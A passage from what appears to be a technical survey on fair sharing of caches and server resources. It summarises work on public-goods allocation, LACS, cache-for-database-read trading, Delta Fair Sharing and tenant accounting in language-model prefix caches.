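Excluding users can also help when they share something other than memory, such as telescope images that may be useful to several laboratories. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider laboratories that bid credits on what to observe, where the operator can delay the release of data to those that do not pay. The guarantees based on ideal utility do not extend naturally to this setting, so Onyeze and colleagues compare the outcome with the core, the set of allocations that no group could improve on for all its members using only the group's own entitlement. They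 find an approximate equilibrium that comes close to the core, with an error that grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of laboratories.

### When files share a busy server

The rules so far guarantee each user a certain number of hits, but a read from memory can still be slow if the server is busy. *LACS* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two servers. Each server stores one file from each user, can keep one file in memory and can send 5 files a second. User A reads each of its two files once a second, and user B reads each of its two files 3 times a second. Max-min fairness and the fixed partition both give each user a hit rate of 50 per cent.

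However, the shared servers each receive 4 requests a second, so A's average network delay is 1/(5 − 4), or 1 second. If A had half of each server's capacity to itself, its delay would be 1/(2.5 − 1), or 0.67 seconds. As in the network switch, the queue is first-come-first-served, so a heavy sender slows everyone down.

LACS therefore guarantees each user an average read time no longer than it would have with a private share of both cache and bandwidth. It first looks for an efficient way to share. If this leaves any user worse off than with a private share, LACS takes the cache space of those who request more than their share of the total bandwidth and gives it to the others. In the example, A could then keep both its files in memory. This would make up for the longer queue if a disk read takes at least two thirds of a second. If the extra space is not enough, LACS also limits the bandwidth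 of the heavy users, starting with the heaviest.

In a test with 30 servers and 15 users, five of them heavy, LACS reduced average read times by up to 80.4 per cent compared with max-min fairness, and by 25.3 per cent on average. The one user whose bandwidth it limited had slightly slower reads than under isolation. The proof of the guarantee assumes that a heavy user's delay under isolation is infinite, because the user's queue would keep growing, but the delay is finite in a test of limited length. LACS also takes users' requests as given and does not address lying.

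Tenants with separate caches can still gain by trading cache space for database reads. *Cache-Centric Multi-Resource Allocation for Storage Services* (Ye, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) considers tenants who each have a cache in front of a shared database. A tenant that handles 20,000 requests a second needs 12,000 database reads if 60 per cent of requests miss the cache, but only 8,000 if 40 per cent do. The method moves cache space to the tenants whose misses fall most, uses some of the saved reads to compensate those who gave up space, and divides the rest among all tenants. Throughput was up to 1.9 times as high as under an equal split, and the method is designed so that no tenant does worse. Dominant resource fairness misses these trades because it assumes that throughput rises in proportion to resources.

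Reclaiming cache space also takes time, because the system has to read the owner's files from disk again. *Delta Fair Sharing* therefore guarantees each user its share within a chosen time limit, and leaves idle any space the system could not return in time. Suppose a user's share of a write buffer, which holds data waiting to go to disk, is 100 MB. If the system can free 50 MB a second and the limit is 200 milliseconds, it can lend out only 10 MB of that share. With a limit of zero, the rule becomes a fixed partition.

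The question of whose allowance shared contents should count against also arises in newer caches. Servers that run language models store intermediate results for the opening text of a request, to reuse when another request begins the same way. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, count each new block against the group of users that added it, and remove blocks first from groups that have exceeded their allowance. In one test, one group flooded the cache with text that it never reused. The affected group's hit rate was 4.9 per cent when the server removed the least recently used blocks, and 84.9 per cent under the new rule. But each group can find only its own blocks, so two groups with the same opening text still store it twice. They leave open how to assign ownership of a block that several groups use, and how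 to count it against their allowances.
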